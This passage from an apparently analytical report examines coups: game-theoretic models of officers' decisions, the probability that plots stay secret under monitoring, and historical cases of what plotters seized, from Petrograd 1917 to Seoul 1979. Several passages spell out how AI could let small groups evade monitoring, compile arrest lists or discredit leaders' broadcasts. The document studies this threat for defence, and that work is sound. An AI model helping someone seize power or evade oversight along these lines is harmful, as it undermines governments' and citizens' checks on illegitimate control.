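*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) gives the general formula. The officer joins when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *b*/*k*), where *b* is the advantage of having joined if the coup succeeds and *k* is the cost of having joined if it fails. Here *b* is 2, the difference between +1 and −1, and *k* is 4.

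Monitoring can change both *k* and *b*. If good records let the government identify and punish everyone who joined a failed coup, *k* might rise from 4 to 8, and the officer would then want an 80% chance of success before joining. But if officers expect the plotters to take over those records and use them to find and punish whoever resisted, the penalty for opposing a successful coup might rise from 1 point to 4. With *k* still at 4, *b* would rise to 5 and the threshold would fall to 44%. The same records can therefore deter officers from joining a coup or push them to join, depending on who they think will control the records afterward.

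The calculation does not explain how the officer forms his estimate. His estimate depends on what he expects other officers to do, and their choices depend on what they expect him to do. Economists often handle this circularity with a global game, a coordination game in which each player gets a slightly different, imperfect reading of the regime's strength. Those small differences usually leave only one stable outcome, whereas a game with perfect information could have several.

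When the readings are almost exact, the coup in Baker and colleagues' model succeeds if the share of potential participants needed to topple the regime is no more than *b*/(*b* + *k*), which is one third in the example. An officer who is undecided about joining cannot tell how many others will join, so he treats every share from none to all as equally likely. If the coup needs a third of the army, he puts its chance of success at two thirds, which is just enough for him to join. A regime that 40% of the army could overthrow would therefore survive, even if every officer would join a coup that was certain to win.

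People do not always behave as global games predict. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave those predictions only limited support, and others in which models of less sophisticated reasoning fitted the players' choices better. The numbers above are therefore more useful for judging which way a change pushes people than for predicting a particular coup.

### Objections to Singh's theory

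Rabinowitz and Orbach both raise Turkey's failed coup of 2016, in which the plotters seized a broadcaster and aired their announcement. Singh answers in On the Media that the plotters left rival channels on air and had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, so no general had staked his name on winning. *Turkey* (2017), an article in the Journal of Democracy, lends him some support. According to the article, the ruling party's control of conventional and social media helped it mobilise people against the coup, which suggests that the government was better placed than the plotters to make its victory seem certain.

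That is a reasonable defence of Singh's theory, but it makes the theory harder to test. If every broadcast made during a failed coup counts afterwards as a bad one, no case can contradict the theory. A fair test would have people grade the broadcasts without knowing how each coup ended.

Loyalty is a more serious difficulty. Singh presents a 1967 attempt in Ghana as a near success, in which the plotters controlled the messages and left senior officers too uncertain to resist. Rabinowitz points out that it collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. The worked example can include loyal officers. If breaking his oath lowers an officer's payoff by one more point whatever happens, he joins only when the chance of success is above 83%. If it lowers his payoff by three points, he never joins, even if he is certain the coup will succeed. A few such officers in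 the right places can stop a coup that everyone else expects to succeed. Singh's theory therefore describes undecided officers, and its usefulness in a given country depends on how many there are.

Orbach also objects to Singh's evidence. Singh's data begin in 1950, which leaves out the many coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Orbach, a historian of two of the missing cases, thinks they show that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler was alive. The conspirators kept claiming that the whole army supported them, but the claim was no longer believable once officers knew he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered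 the army to put down the revolt. Almost no one in the army could disobey him, because they considered him divine.

Both cases fit a modified version of Singh's theory. Each officer could infer from the emperor's order what all the others would now do, much as officers in Spain could from Juan Carlos's broadcast. They could do so because they shared a belief about the emperor. Ideology can therefore determine whose announcements people find credible, even if few officers choose a side out of conviction. Rabinowitz makes a similar point about legitimacy, suggesting that plotters may fail to make a convincing case because the government is popular. These examples contradict Singh's stronger claim that ideology doesn't matter during a coup.

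Researchers also disagree about why rank matters. Singh found that coups from the top of the army succeed almost 70% of the time, against less than 30% for those from the bottom, according to *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*. He thinks this is because generals can more easily convince others that the outcome is settled. Sutton notes that generals may also command more force, which the view of coups as battles would predict. The statistics can't separate the two explanations, so Singh's argument depends heavily on his interviews.

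His book offers less on self-coups. In one of his Ghanaian cases, from 1975, the military ruler, Acheampong, purged mid-level officers and centralised power. Rabinowitz thinks this was an ordinary authoritarian purge that gives the theory only nominal support. A leader who already holds office has no change of government to announce and only needs officers to keep obeying.

### Adding monitoring

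Singh's theory mainly concerns the hours after a coup begins, but monitoring might stop a plot before then. In the simplest model, each of *n* plotters independently has the same probability *q* of being discovered. The probability that none is discovered, and the plot stays secret, is therefore (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Plotters | Chance of discovering each one | Chance the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|
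| 20 | 2% | 67% |
| 20 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 73% |

Better monitoring hurts large plots far more than small ones. If members are discovered independently and one discovery exposes the whole plot, raising the chance of discovering each member from 2% to 10% raises the chance that a plot of twenty is exposed from about 33% to 88%. For a plot of three, the chance of exposure is only about 27% even at the higher rate. A group that wants at least an even chance of secrecy can have up to 34 members at 2%, but only six at 10%.

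This matters a great deal for AI-enabled coups, whose defining feature is that AI replaces human collaborators. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup by twenty people has a 70% chance of success once it starts, and a coup by three people has a 40% chance. Under weak monitoring, the larger plot has the better overall chance, 47% against 38%. Under strong monitoring, its chance falls to 9%, while the smaller plot still has 29%. Stronger monitoring has therefore reduced the best available plot's chance from 47% to 29%. Now suppose that AI lets the three people do the work of twenty. Their overall chance under strong monitoring rises to 51%, slightly more than the twenty had under weak monitoring, so AI has cancelled the whole benefit of the stronger system.

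Replacing seventeen people with software removes seventeen potential informers, but the AI's own activity could still give the plotters away. Monitoring aimed at people would miss this activity, so detection would depend on the company or army keeping logs of what its AI systems do and on someone outside the plot reading them.

The formula also assumes that whoever runs the monitoring system wants to catch the plotters. If the head of the surveillance agency belongs to the plot and can suppress nine out of ten reports about the plotters, each plotter's chance of being discovered falls from 10% to 1%. A plot of twenty people then has an 82% chance of staying secret, up from 12%. A president planning a self-coup may have even less to fear, since the agency reports to him and might not regard his preparations as a plot. Monitoring therefore deters outsiders, junior officers and rival factions,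 but not the people who run it, and it may even help them by exposing the only groups that could organise against them.

### Where the secrecy calculation breaks down

In real plots, the discovery of one member is rarely independent of the discovery of others. Plotters talk to one another, and one arrest or one search of telephone records can expose the rest. This dependence could raise or lower the risk to large plots. In the extreme case where a single event, such as an informer reaching the police, exposes either everyone or nobody, a 10% risk remains 10% for any number of plotters.

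If contact between members is what exposes a plot, however, size may matter more than the formula implies. Three people form three pairs, while twenty form 190. If monitoring has a 1% chance of detecting any given pair, the group of three stays secret 97% of the time and the group of twenty only 15%. Systems that link phone, travel and camera records are good at finding associations, so counting pairs may describe them better than treating each plotter separately. Few plots involve contact between every pair, though, and conspirators often keep members apart to reduce this risk.

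The length of the planning also matters. If each person's 10% chance of discovery applies every month, three people who plot for six months have the same 15% chance of staying secret. AI that shortened the planning would therefore make a plot more likely to stay secret even if it replaced nobody. The chance of discovery varies between people, since security services watch some officers closely and ignore others. Plotters also change their behaviour once they know how a monitoring system works.

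Finally, detecting a plot may not stop it and can trigger the attempt, especially if officers learn of the coming arrests before the police arrive. Shortly before the 2016 coup attempt, the Turkish government was preparing arrest warrants for officers it accused of belonging to the Gülenist movement, and The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed* reports that the plotters rushed to act first. An attempt made early may, however, be less well executed.

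### Surviving regimes and patient plotters

All these calculations treat a coup as a single event, but officers remember earlier attempts. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who each want to join only if others do, and who can all see whether the regime has survived past attempts. Once a regime survives its first attempt, it is common knowledge that the regime is fairly strong. Officers may then not rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects that nobody else will. The model also allows outcomes in which later coups occur, so early survival does not guarantee safety.

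Little's argument implies that monitoring deters plots as well as catching them, because publicly exposing one early conspiracy shows every other officer that the regime is hard to overthrow. It also suggests that monitoring makes the most difference early on, since officers' expectations may later be enough to deter coups without it.

Roughly half of all coup attempts succeed. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that this rate reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, rather than how vulnerable governments are, because plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging. On this account, it is unsurprising that the success rate has hardly changed while the number of attempts has fallen sharply.

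Baker and colleagues count 376 country-years with a successful coup and 463 with a failed one between 1950 and 2021, a success rate of 45%. If plotters judge their chances accurately and act as soon as the odds are good enough, the joining formula implies that they value winning about 1.2 times as much as they fear losing. The same rate would also fit more cautious plotters who overestimate their chances.

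Capozza's point implies that a steady success rate among coup attempts is no evidence that monitoring has failed. If a new monitoring system makes plotting more dangerous, some plotters will give up and others will wait for a better moment. The number of attempts falls, but those that remain may succeed as often as before, or more often.

In Capozza's model, the plotters' strength comes from arms, command and closeness to the ruler, and extra people add nothing. Because the winners purge the losers, officers who would rather wait hurry to choose a side. A reputation for brutality can therefore help a coup, unless it makes officers too afraid of the new junta to join it. Capozza also concludes that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them.

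The worked example shows why that could be so. If a nervous government punishes even loyal officers after a failed coup, lowering each one's payoff by 2 points, loyalty is worth less and the threshold for joining falls from 67% to 50%. Accurate monitoring would let a ruler punish only plotters, which keeps loyalty worthwhile. Inaccurate monitoring would make loyalty less worthwhile, because officers who think they may be falsely accused have less to lose by rebelling.

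Baker and colleagues used their historical data to estimate how changes in information would have affected past coups. In their simulation, giving potential participants more reliable information barely changed the number of successful coups, which rounded to 173 with or without it. It mostly reduced mistakes. For example, the number of cases in which many people joined a coup that then failed fell from three to about one.

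The simulation does not test Singh's account, which makes information central, so this result does not count against it. The simulation makes each participant's private reading of the regime more accurate, whereas "making a fact" means pushing everyone's beliefs in one direction with a public and possibly false message. The simulation also cannot show whether monitoring deters coups, because Baker and colleagues assume that an attempt occurs whenever its expected benefits are positive, however strong the regime is. If Capozza is right that plotters time their attempts by their chances of success, that assumption leaves out the main way monitoring would prevent an attempt. Baker and colleagues also had no direct measure of how many people joined each coup and inferred it from labels such as "popular" and "conspiratorial".

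### When the public can reverse a coup

In Singh's account, civilians have little influence over a coup's outcome. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, 2021) instead starts from the possibility that crowds will come out to restore a deposed ruler. The ruler wants people to stay at home before a coup but to take to the streets after one.

In one model, citizens are unsure whether the ruler is good or bad. The ruler decides how free the media will be before he knows what they will report about him. Free media reveal the truth and fully censored media reveal nothing. An officer then decides whether to attempt a coup, and citizens decide whether to protest against whoever is in charge. Protesting is a burden, so they need a good reason to do it.

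Suppose citizens think there is a 40% chance that the ruler is bad, and the model's other values are those Boleslavsky and colleagues use to illustrate it. With no threat of a coup, the ruler is certain to survive under censorship, because citizens are not worried enough to protest. Under a free press, his chance of survival drops to 80%, because citizens might learn that he is bad and overthrow him.

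The threat of a coup can make the ruler prefer a free press to censorship. Under censorship, the officer expects few people to turn out for a ruler they doubt, so he attempts a coup, and the public restores the ruler only 10% of the time. Under a free press, the ruler survives whenever he turns out to be good, which is 60% of the time. If citizens see only a 20% chance that the ruler is bad, the officer would not attempt a coup even under censorship, so the ruler goes back to censoring.

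Boleslavsky and colleagues also consider an officer who knows more about the ruler than the public does. Because officers have more reason to remove a bad ruler, a coup is then evidence against him and makes citizens less willing to defend him. The ruler responds by allowing full media freedom, whatever the public initially thinks of him.

The model assumes the ruler commits to a media policy before he knows whether the news will be good, while many real rulers can censor a story when it appears. Still, it shows how controlling what people can learn and say can hurt a ruler. A national system for blocking communications would help a ruler who faced protests, but plotters who captured it could use it to keep his supporters from learning of the coup in time to help him. Boleslavsky et al. give the example of Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964. The Soviet public heard about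 it only after the new leaders had replaced his guards and sidelined his allies.

The same reasoning supports Kulveit and colleagues' point that the threat of a coup restrains autocrats. In this model, a ruler only ever permits a free press because of that threat. Without it, he would return to full censorship, and citizens would find it harder to recognise a self-coup and organise against it.

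## Case histories of what coup plotters seized first

If Singh is right that a coup depends mainly on what officers expect one another to do, plotters should seize a broadcasting station first. An older school of thought favored the power station and the telephone exchange. The targets plotters actually seized, and the results, give some idea of which parts of a modern monitoring system they would have wanted.

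### Malaparte's account of Petrograd

Curzio Malaparte's *The Technique of Coup d'Etat* (1931) makes the classic argument for seizing power stations and telephone exchanges first. Malaparte, an Italian writer who had joined the Fascist movement, argued that control of a modern state depends on control of its technical services, such as electricity, telephones, telegraphs, gas, water and railways. His main example is the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, on 24 and 25 October 1917 (6 and 7 November in today's calendar).

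In Curzio Malaparte's account, the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, relied on 20,000 loyal men in Petrograd to guard palaces, ministries and headquarters. Leon Trotsky, who organised the insurrection, ignored the palaces and ministries. For ten days, small groups from a force of about a thousand workers, soldiers and sailors wandered through the telephone exchanges and railway stations, unnoticed in a city full of deserters. On 24 October they took the main telegraph office, the bridges over the Neva, the power stations, the gasworks and the railway stations. Kerensky's ministers still held office but, according to Malaparte, could no longer govern.

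Trotsky did not attack the ministers until the following day. Malaparte explains that delegates to the congress of soviets, the elected workers' and soldiers' councils, would not believe the Bolsheviks had won until they heard that the ministers were prisoners. This is hard to reconcile with Malaparte's theory that holding the power stations amounted to holding the state, since even the Bolsheviks' own allies did not see it that way. Malaparte also has Trotsky say that he waited until he was sure the garrison would not rescue the government, which suggests that the soldiers' choice mattered at least as much as control of the gasworks.

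### Historians on Malaparte

Trotsky replied in a 1932 lecture in Copenhagen, *In Defence Of October*. He called the dialogues Malaparte gave him and Lenin a complete invention, and asked why successful revolutions were so rare if a few technical recipes were enough. Trotsky wanted people to remember October as a mass uprising, and pointed out that peasants had revolted in 482 of Russia's 642 districts that autumn. His question is a good one despite this bias.

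Malaparte's story also contradicts itself. It places Lenin in his room at Bolshevik headquarters at six in the evening on 24 October, hearing that the insurrection is over, but has him leave his hiding place to go there the next day. Malaparte writes that the Bolsheviks controlled every means of communication by the evening of the 24th, but according to Trotsky's own history, the government summoned politicians to the Winter Palace by telephone at nine o'clock that evening.

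Malaparte's portrayal of Felix Dzerzhinsky, later the head of the secret police, raises another difficulty. Malaparte describes him as Trotsky's fiercest critic, who wanted to send the masses against the palaces. But *The Decisive Hours* (2017), a repost of a Soviet-era account, says the party's Central Committee assigned Dzerzhinsky to occupy the post and telegraph office. Soviet authors had reason to credit the committee at Trotsky's expense, but if this account is right, the interest in communications was the party's, not Trotsky's alone.

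Malaparte was not a careful witness about his own life either. *Un popolo di migratori, di sognatori, di adoratori dell'infinito* (Perna 2023) examines his claim that the adopted son of the novelist Maxim Gorky taught him some Russian in January 1915, when both were serving in France, but Malaparte did not enlist there until 18 February. The discrepancy is small, but much of his account of October rests on conversations he says he had in Russia in 1929.

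Professional historians mostly argue about popular support. Richard Pipes comes closest to Malaparte. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his *A Concise History of the Russian Revolution*, he describes a coup by a tightly organised conspiracy, with a show of mass participation but almost no mass involvement. Alexander Rabinowitch rejects that picture, though a reviewer of his work in The New York Review of Books doubts that serious historians ever held it. The reviewer also draws a distinction that may explain more than either view, which is that the masses wanted power to pass to the soviets but did not necessarily want the Bolshevik party to rule. Soldiers who felt that way had little reason to die for Kerensky. On the usual estimates, some 2,000 people defended his government against tens of thousands of sailors and Red Guards, the Bolsheviks' armed workers, an imbalance that skill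 with telephone cables could not have produced.

A revolt a few days later tests Malaparte's theory better than any memoir. On 29 October several hundred officer cadets rose against the Bolsheviks and took the Petrograd telephone exchange. Nobody joined them, so the exchange was of little use. Sailors with an armoured car retook it that afternoon, and the revolt collapsed.

Events in Moscow lend some support to Malaparte's argument. The Bolsheviks there agreed that they should seize power but, according to Trotsky, had not settled how. They took the city after about a week of heavy fighting. Preparation probably saved lives and time in Petrograd, though the government's supporters also resisted much harder in Moscow.

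The Bolsheviks valued communications. The Soviet *History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.* reports that telephone contact between Petrograd and Moscow was down all day on 24 October, and people in Moscow did not know what was happening in the capital. It also reports that at ten the next morning the insurgents announced the overthrow of the government, which still held the Winter Palace and the military headquarters. The announcement was an early and successful example of what Singh calls "making a fact".

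### What Luttwak's targets are for

In *Coup d'État* (1968), Luttwak ranks targets by what they let a government do in the first hours of a coup. Among people, he puts first those who can send armed men, such as the ministers of defence and the interior and whoever coordinates them. He says that a minister of economic planning can wait, however important in normal times, and that a popular ceremonial president should stay in place because he makes the new regime look legitimate.

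He applies the same test to buildings and networks. Broadcasting comes first because it establishes the plotters' authority. Telecommunications matter because the government could use them to reach any forces still loyal to it. Roads and airports matter because even a small loyal unit could upset the balance if it arrived early enough. A unit that arrives after most of the army and civil service have accepted the new government is just "the isolated band of rebels".

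Some targets have only symbolic value. During Ghana's 1966 coup, the plotters fought their way into Flagstaff House, the presidential residence, although President Nkrumah was away and the building contained nothing important. Luttwak thinks they were right to seize it because people in Accra associated it with power.

His best example of a missed target comes from Moscow in July 1918, when the Left Socialist Revolutionaries rose against the Bolsheviks. They had infiltrated part of the Cheka, the Bolshevik secret police, and they arrested its head, Dzerzhinsky. They took the telegraph office and sent cables across Russia asking for political support. But they did not take the telephone office, and Lenin summoned the troops who crushed them by telephone.

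Luttwak also notes that blocking others from using a network is easier than using it oneself. In Poland's 1926 coup, each side could stop the other's trains, but neither could get its own troops through by rail in time to decide the outcome.

The preface to the 2016 revised edition warns that plotters can no longer expect to gain much from seizing "the radio station", since even small countries may have a dozen and people increasingly rely on social media. A later chapter still calls control of the mass media the plotters' most important weapon for establishing their authority. Both statements can be true if the official channel now matters more for its authority than for the size of its audience. Several governments and juntas have since restricted internet communications simply by ordering network operators to do so, contrary to the book's claim that only power cuts can reduce them, and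 then only gradually.

### Six cases compared

| Case | First targets | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd, October 1917 | Telegraph office, bridges and stations, then the telephone exchange | Control the capital before the congress of soviets met | Succeeded |
| Berlin, July 1944 | The home army's headquarters and teleprinters | Issue emergency orders in the army's name | Failed the same night |
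| Saigon, November 1960 | Government buildings, military radio and the airport; the public radio station hours later | Surround the president and force him to give up power | Failed the next day |
| Athens, April 1967 | Defence ministry, communications centres and leading politicians | Put an anti-communist emergency plan into effect | Succeeded overnight |
| Moscow, August 1991 | The president's telephone lines, state television and main streets | Isolate the president and present emergency rule as settled | Failed on the third day |
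| Turkey, July 2016 | Bridges, airport, the chief of staff and the state broadcaster | Show that the armed forces had taken over | Failed by morning |

The plotters in Berlin and Athens each used an existing plan. Germany's home army had one called Valkyrie for putting down unrest, for example among the country's millions of forced labourers, and Hitler had approved it. Officers who wanted to remove him adapted the plan so that, once he was dead, army units would occupy ministries and disarm the SS. Most of the soldiers would not need to know about the plot, because they would be following an emergency order that came through the proper channel.

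On 20 July 1944 a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia failed to kill him. An accomplice there could block communications only for a while, and the plotters in Berlin lost several hours before sending the main Valkyrie orders. Even so, the plan began to work. Major Otto Remer's guard battalion sealed off the government quarter, and in Paris the army arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and security police.

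Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, still had a working telephone and used it to put Major Remer through to Hitler, who told him to crush the revolt. Soldiers had occupied Berlin's broadcasting centre but had not stopped the transmissions, so German radio could announce that Hitler was alive. The plan relied on Remer obeying the chain of command without question, and Hitler was still at the top of it.

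In Greece, a group of mostly middle-ranking officers seized power using Prometheus, a plan for responding to a communist uprising or war. On the night of 21 April 1967 they won over the chief of the army staff, who put the plan into effect. Units across the country took up their positions as they would have in a real emergency. Small teams arrested politicians and thousands of suspected left-wingers from lists drawn up in advance.

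The only person in Athens who might have played Hitler's part was King Constantine, but he did not publicly oppose the plotters and swore in their government that day. When he attempted a counter-coup in December, he broadcast his message on Radio Larissa. Luttwak notes that the station's weak transmitter and unusual wavelength reached only a fraction of the population, and that what should have been a command sounded like an appeal for help. He considers this one of several reasons the king failed.

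The 1960 coup in Saigon is a clearer case of a leader who could still communicate. *Telegram From the Ambassador in Vietnam (Durbrow) to the Department of State* (1960), sent that afternoon, reports that paratroopers began the coup at about 3:30 in the morning. They attacked President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace, disarmed the police, set up roadblocks and took control of the airport and the military radio system. They tried to seize a senior minister, Nguyen Dinh Thuan, at home, but he escaped and was on the telephone to the American embassy by 6:50.

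The rebels did not yet hold Radio Saigon. From 9:40 the station repeated a message in Diem's voice every five minutes, telling listeners that some middle-ranking officers had attempted a coup and ordering tanks and a battalion to come from My Tho, a town to the south-west. The rebels did not broadcast their own announcement until about noon. By 2:15 p.m., Thuan had told Durbrow that the armour had reached the edge of the city. Diem kept the rebels talking until enough loyal troops had arrived, and the coup collapsed the next day.

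The 1991 plotters in Moscow did better at silencing the head of state. They cut Mikhail Gorbachev's telephone lines at his holiday house in Crimea, and state television announced emergency rule the following morning. One plotter, Vladimir Kryuchkov, was chairman of the KGB, which had more experience of watching people than almost any other organisation. The plotters knew where to find their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. KGB commandos were near his country house outside Moscow that morning, but the plotters had not agreed to arrest him and the commandos had no order to do so. Yeltsin reached the republic's parliament building, where the telephones worked, and that evening's television news showed him speaking from a tank. Commanders then balked at storming the building.

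In Turkey, soldiers closed the bridges over the Bosphorus, moved on Istanbul's main airport and seized the state broadcaster. Singh told On the Media that such places mostly show who is in charge, and that a parliament building has no tactical relevance. A team sent to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan at his holiday hotel arrived after he had left. Shortly after midnight, he appeared on CNN Türk by video call, on a phone the presenter held up to the camera, and asked his supporters to go into the streets. The plotters shut the channel down only after he had spoken.

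A missed target does not by itself explain why a coup failed, since one can be found after any failed coup. The successful plotters in Petrograd missed targets too, and the government could still telephone from the Winter Palace on the first evening. Few scholars have studied failed coups, as War on the Rocks points out in its review of Singh's book. Comparisons also tend to rely on a handful of famous events. One reviewed in The Spectator (1962) covered six coups, including Petrograd and the July 1944 plot. Such small selections can show what purpose a target served, but not how much seizing it raised the chance of success.

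### Recent coups and internet shutdowns

State television was still a target in Benin on 7 December 2025, when a group of soldiers went on air to announce that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Within hours, the interior minister said in an online video that the attempt had failed. Nigeria sent fighter jets at Benin's request to help dislodge the plotters from the station and a military camp, and Talon addressed the country that evening.

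Something similar had happened in neighbouring Togo in November 1966. Ruth First's *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970) describes a coup attempt by civilians, including some of the government's most senior administrators. They printed leaflets on the government's presses, its daily newspaper called for a change of government, and their leader, a lawyer, occupied the radio station in the capital. He announced that the army was behind them, which seems to have been false, and the army cleared demonstrators from the streets at gunpoint. A broadcast can sway officers who are waiting to see what others will do, but the army's commanders knew whether they had joined the coup.

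In Madagascar's coup of October 2025, soldiers at the state broadcaster delayed a speech by President Andry Rajoelina, who eventually delivered it on Facebook from an undisclosed location. The next day a colonel announced on national radio that the army had taken power. Rajoelina had found a way around the blocked station, as Erdoğan had during Turkey's failed coup, but an important army unit had already sided with protesters against him, and he had few forces left to call on.

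Officers in Guinea-Bissau announced on 26 November 2025 that they had taken control, the day before presidential election results were due. The electoral commission later said it could not complete the count because armed men had taken its tally sheets and computers and destroyed the server that held the results. This is a rare example of people targeting a database during a coup, and they wanted to destroy the information rather than use it.

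Shutting down the internet now serves the purpose that cutting telephone wires once did in a coup. Myanmar's army disrupted telephone and internet services in the early hours of its coup on 1 February 2021, while soldiers detained elected politicians. Sudan's generals cut off most internet access on the day they took power in October 2021 and kept it off for more than three weeks. The shutdown in Sudan made it harder for opponents to organise and to send out pictures of the violence, but neighbourhood committees still brought large crowds into the streets within days.

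In Gabon, the government itself shut down the internet on the night of the August 2023 election. Four days later, officers including the head of President Ali Bongo's guard announced on television that they had ended Bongo's rule, and internet access returned soon afterwards. The guard's men could talk to one another in their barracks. A ruler can obstruct a protest by cutting off the public internet, but this does little to stop a plot among people who work together every day.

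### Sorting the targets by function

| Function | Example | Would a monitoring system supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing success | State broadcaster, Turkey 2016 | Hardly at all |
| Cutting the government's links | Gorbachev's telephone lines, 1991 | Yes, if it can block chosen phones or accounts |
| Seizing the leader | Erdoğan's hotel, 2016 | It could find the leader but not make the arrest |
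| Blocking troop movement | Roadblocks in Saigon, 1960 | It could show troops coming but rarely stop them |
| Taking over standing orders | Valkyrie, 1944, and Prometheus, 1967 | Yes, where software enforces lists and restrictions |

Plotters who captured cameras and registers could not use them to address the public, so they would still need a television station, or at least a network able to message every phone. Cameras and registers also lack the symbolic value of a palace. An officer who heard that plotters had taken a data centre would probably not change sides unless he knew what data it held and feared what they might do with his file.

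Monitoring infrastructure with an enforcement function could do much more to cut the government's communications. A national shutdown disrupts banks and hospitals, alerts the whole country that something is wrong, and may hamper the plotters as much as their opponents. The plotters of 1991 needed to cut off only one house in Crimea. Software that could disconnect a few hundred chosen people would let plotters cut off a whole government while everyone else's phones kept working.

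This would work only on networks that the captured system controlled, and security forces often have their own. Luttwak notes that even in 1967 Ghana's police had 63 fixed radio stations, and that the French gendarmerie had links that bypassed the public telephone system. A threatened government most needs to reach those forces, so capturing a civilian system would leave some of the government's most important links intact.

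AI also makes a surviving communications link less useful. Diem's broadcast and Hitler's call to Remer both worked because listeners accepted the voice as real. Now that software can imitate voices, plotters could dismiss a president's genuine appeal as a fake. A video call on live television would be harder to dismiss, but that may soon change.

The six cases suggest that better information would have done little to help plotters find the leader. The Bolsheviks knew that the ministers were in the Winter Palace. The Saigon rebels had Diem surrounded, the German plotters knew exactly where Hitler was, and the KGB had men near Yeltsin's house. In Athens, the plotters had little trouble finding the politicians they wanted. Turkey is the only case in which the plotters clearly went to the wrong place for the leader, and live location data might have changed the outcome there. Such data would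 be more useful to plotters who had to arrest dozens of ministers and commanders at once, since several of the targets would probably be away from home.

The Saigon rebels were uncertain whose side the approaching tanks were on. Durbrow reports that Thuan was counting on the armour from My Tho to save the government, while one of the rebel leaders, Colonel Nguyen Chanh Thi, claimed that its crews had agreed to support him. Roadside cameras could have given the rebels hours of warning that the tanks were coming, but would not have revealed the crews' loyalties. Intercepted messages might have, if the crews had made up their minds and told somebody.

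Software can stop a civilian at a border or a railway station, which might matter in a coup like Turkey's, where crowds helped to defeat the plotters. But soldiers who already have fuel and weapons can drive a tank past a number plate reader, so plotters would still need people to block the road.

Of the things coup plotters seized, standing orders most closely resemble automated enforcement. Valkyrie and Prometheus let a few officers mobilize thousands of soldiers without having to persuade them. Automated enforcement also relies on instructions prepared in advance, which take effect when someone with the right access adds a name to a list. Someone who captured Russia's draft register could direct border officers through it, much as the German plotters directed the home army through Valkyrie.

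A telephone call changed Major Remer's mind, but software would keep enforcing the plotters' list until someone with access reversed the instruction, and the plotters would try to make sure that only they had access. But if the government kept or regained control, it could reverse every restriction at once, whereas in 1944 orders and counter-orders crossed on the teleprinters for hours.

### How far the analogy holds

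Almost everything on these lists was a means of communication or command. None of the plotters in the six cases centred their plan on capturing a surveillance system. A 1917 telephone exchange is therefore a looser analogy for a modern monitoring system than it first appears, and the historical record does not show that surveillance systems decide coups.

This is partly because a coup succeeds or fails within hours or days, and a paper archive takes much longer to search. Plotters also tend to be officers who already know the commanders they need to win over or arrest. Luttwak does discuss state files in his preface, but as part of the machinery that new rulers inherit. He argues that colonial records, vehicles and telecommunications gave the governments of newly independent states crushing power over individuals. On this account, surveillance mainly helps plotters after they have won, when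 they want to find everyone who might resist.

Athens is a partial exception, because its plotters already had arrest lists drawn from earlier surveillance and used them on the first night. Those lists were only as current as their last update. AI could sort linked records of current addresses, phone locations and political associations into a new list in minutes. Plotters could then start tracking down opponents during the coup itself, work that earlier juntas spent weeks on afterwards. They would still need people, or machines that could replace them, to make the arrests.

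The biggest change since these cases is that communication and surveillance now often run on the same equipment. Operators at the Petrograd exchange could connect a call, cut it off or listen in. A mobile network can also locate callers, record whom they speak to and disconnect them without affecting anyone else. Plotters who seize one for Luttwak's reason, to silence the government, may therefore also acquire a surveillance system, whether or not they intended to. The historical analogy is strong for such networks but weak for street cameras and identity registers, which carry no messages between a government and its troops.

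Most of these plotters also did not control what they needed at the start. A president attempting a self-coup already controls the state broadcaster, the official telephone lines and the emergency plans, and the head of a powerful security service may control some of them, as Chun Doo-hwan did in Seoul in 1979. Such people risk being disobeyed, so enforcement functions would help them more than most of the targets that other plotters have to storm.

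## Case histories of surveillance agencies in seizures of power

Several heads of surveillance agencies have taken part in struggles for power, including Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB chairman who joined the 1991 Moscow plot. Some of the others won and some lost, including one who never made an open bid for power. Their cases are the most directly relevant to whether monitoring helps someone take over a state. Three of them are from South Korea, and two of those occurred within seven weeks of each other.

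### Two intelligence chiefs in Seoul, 1979

Park Chung Hee took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961, and by 1979 he relied on two agencies to warn him of another. The Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) watched politicians, students and journalists. The Military Security Command watched the armed forces. The government had created the command in 1977 by merging the security units of the army, navy and air force under the defence minister. Its officers served alongside ordinary units and reported on them through a separate channel.

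On the evening of 26 October, the KCIA's director, Kim Jae-gyu, shot Park dead at dinner in an agency compound near the presidential residence. He had invited the army chief of staff, General Jeong Seung-hwa, to dine in another building there. According to the official investigation, Kim asked Jeong to take command of the situation, and Jeong refused. The two men drove to army headquarters instead of KCIA headquarters. There, a presidential aide who had seen the shooting told the others that Kim had fired, and Jeong ordered Kim's arrest. The authorities hanged Kim the following May.

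Kim's agency could listen to almost anyone in the country, but he had no troops and no general willing to lend him any. Whether he wanted to rule is still in dispute. He told the military court that he had killed Park to restore democracy, but it convicted him of murder for the purpose of insurrection. In 2025 the Seoul High Court granted his family a retrial. If Kim had no plan to govern, his failure to gain power is weaker evidence about the limits of surveillance.

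The killing gave the Security Command, which watched the army, its opportunity. The acting president, Choi Kyu-hah, declared martial law throughout the country except on Jeju island. Jeong became martial law commander and lawfully appointed Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who had headed the Security Command since early that year, to lead the investigation of the assassination. The appointment also gave Chun control of the civilian agencies, because his joint investigation headquarters had authority over the police, the prosecutors and the KCIA, whose director was now a murder suspect.

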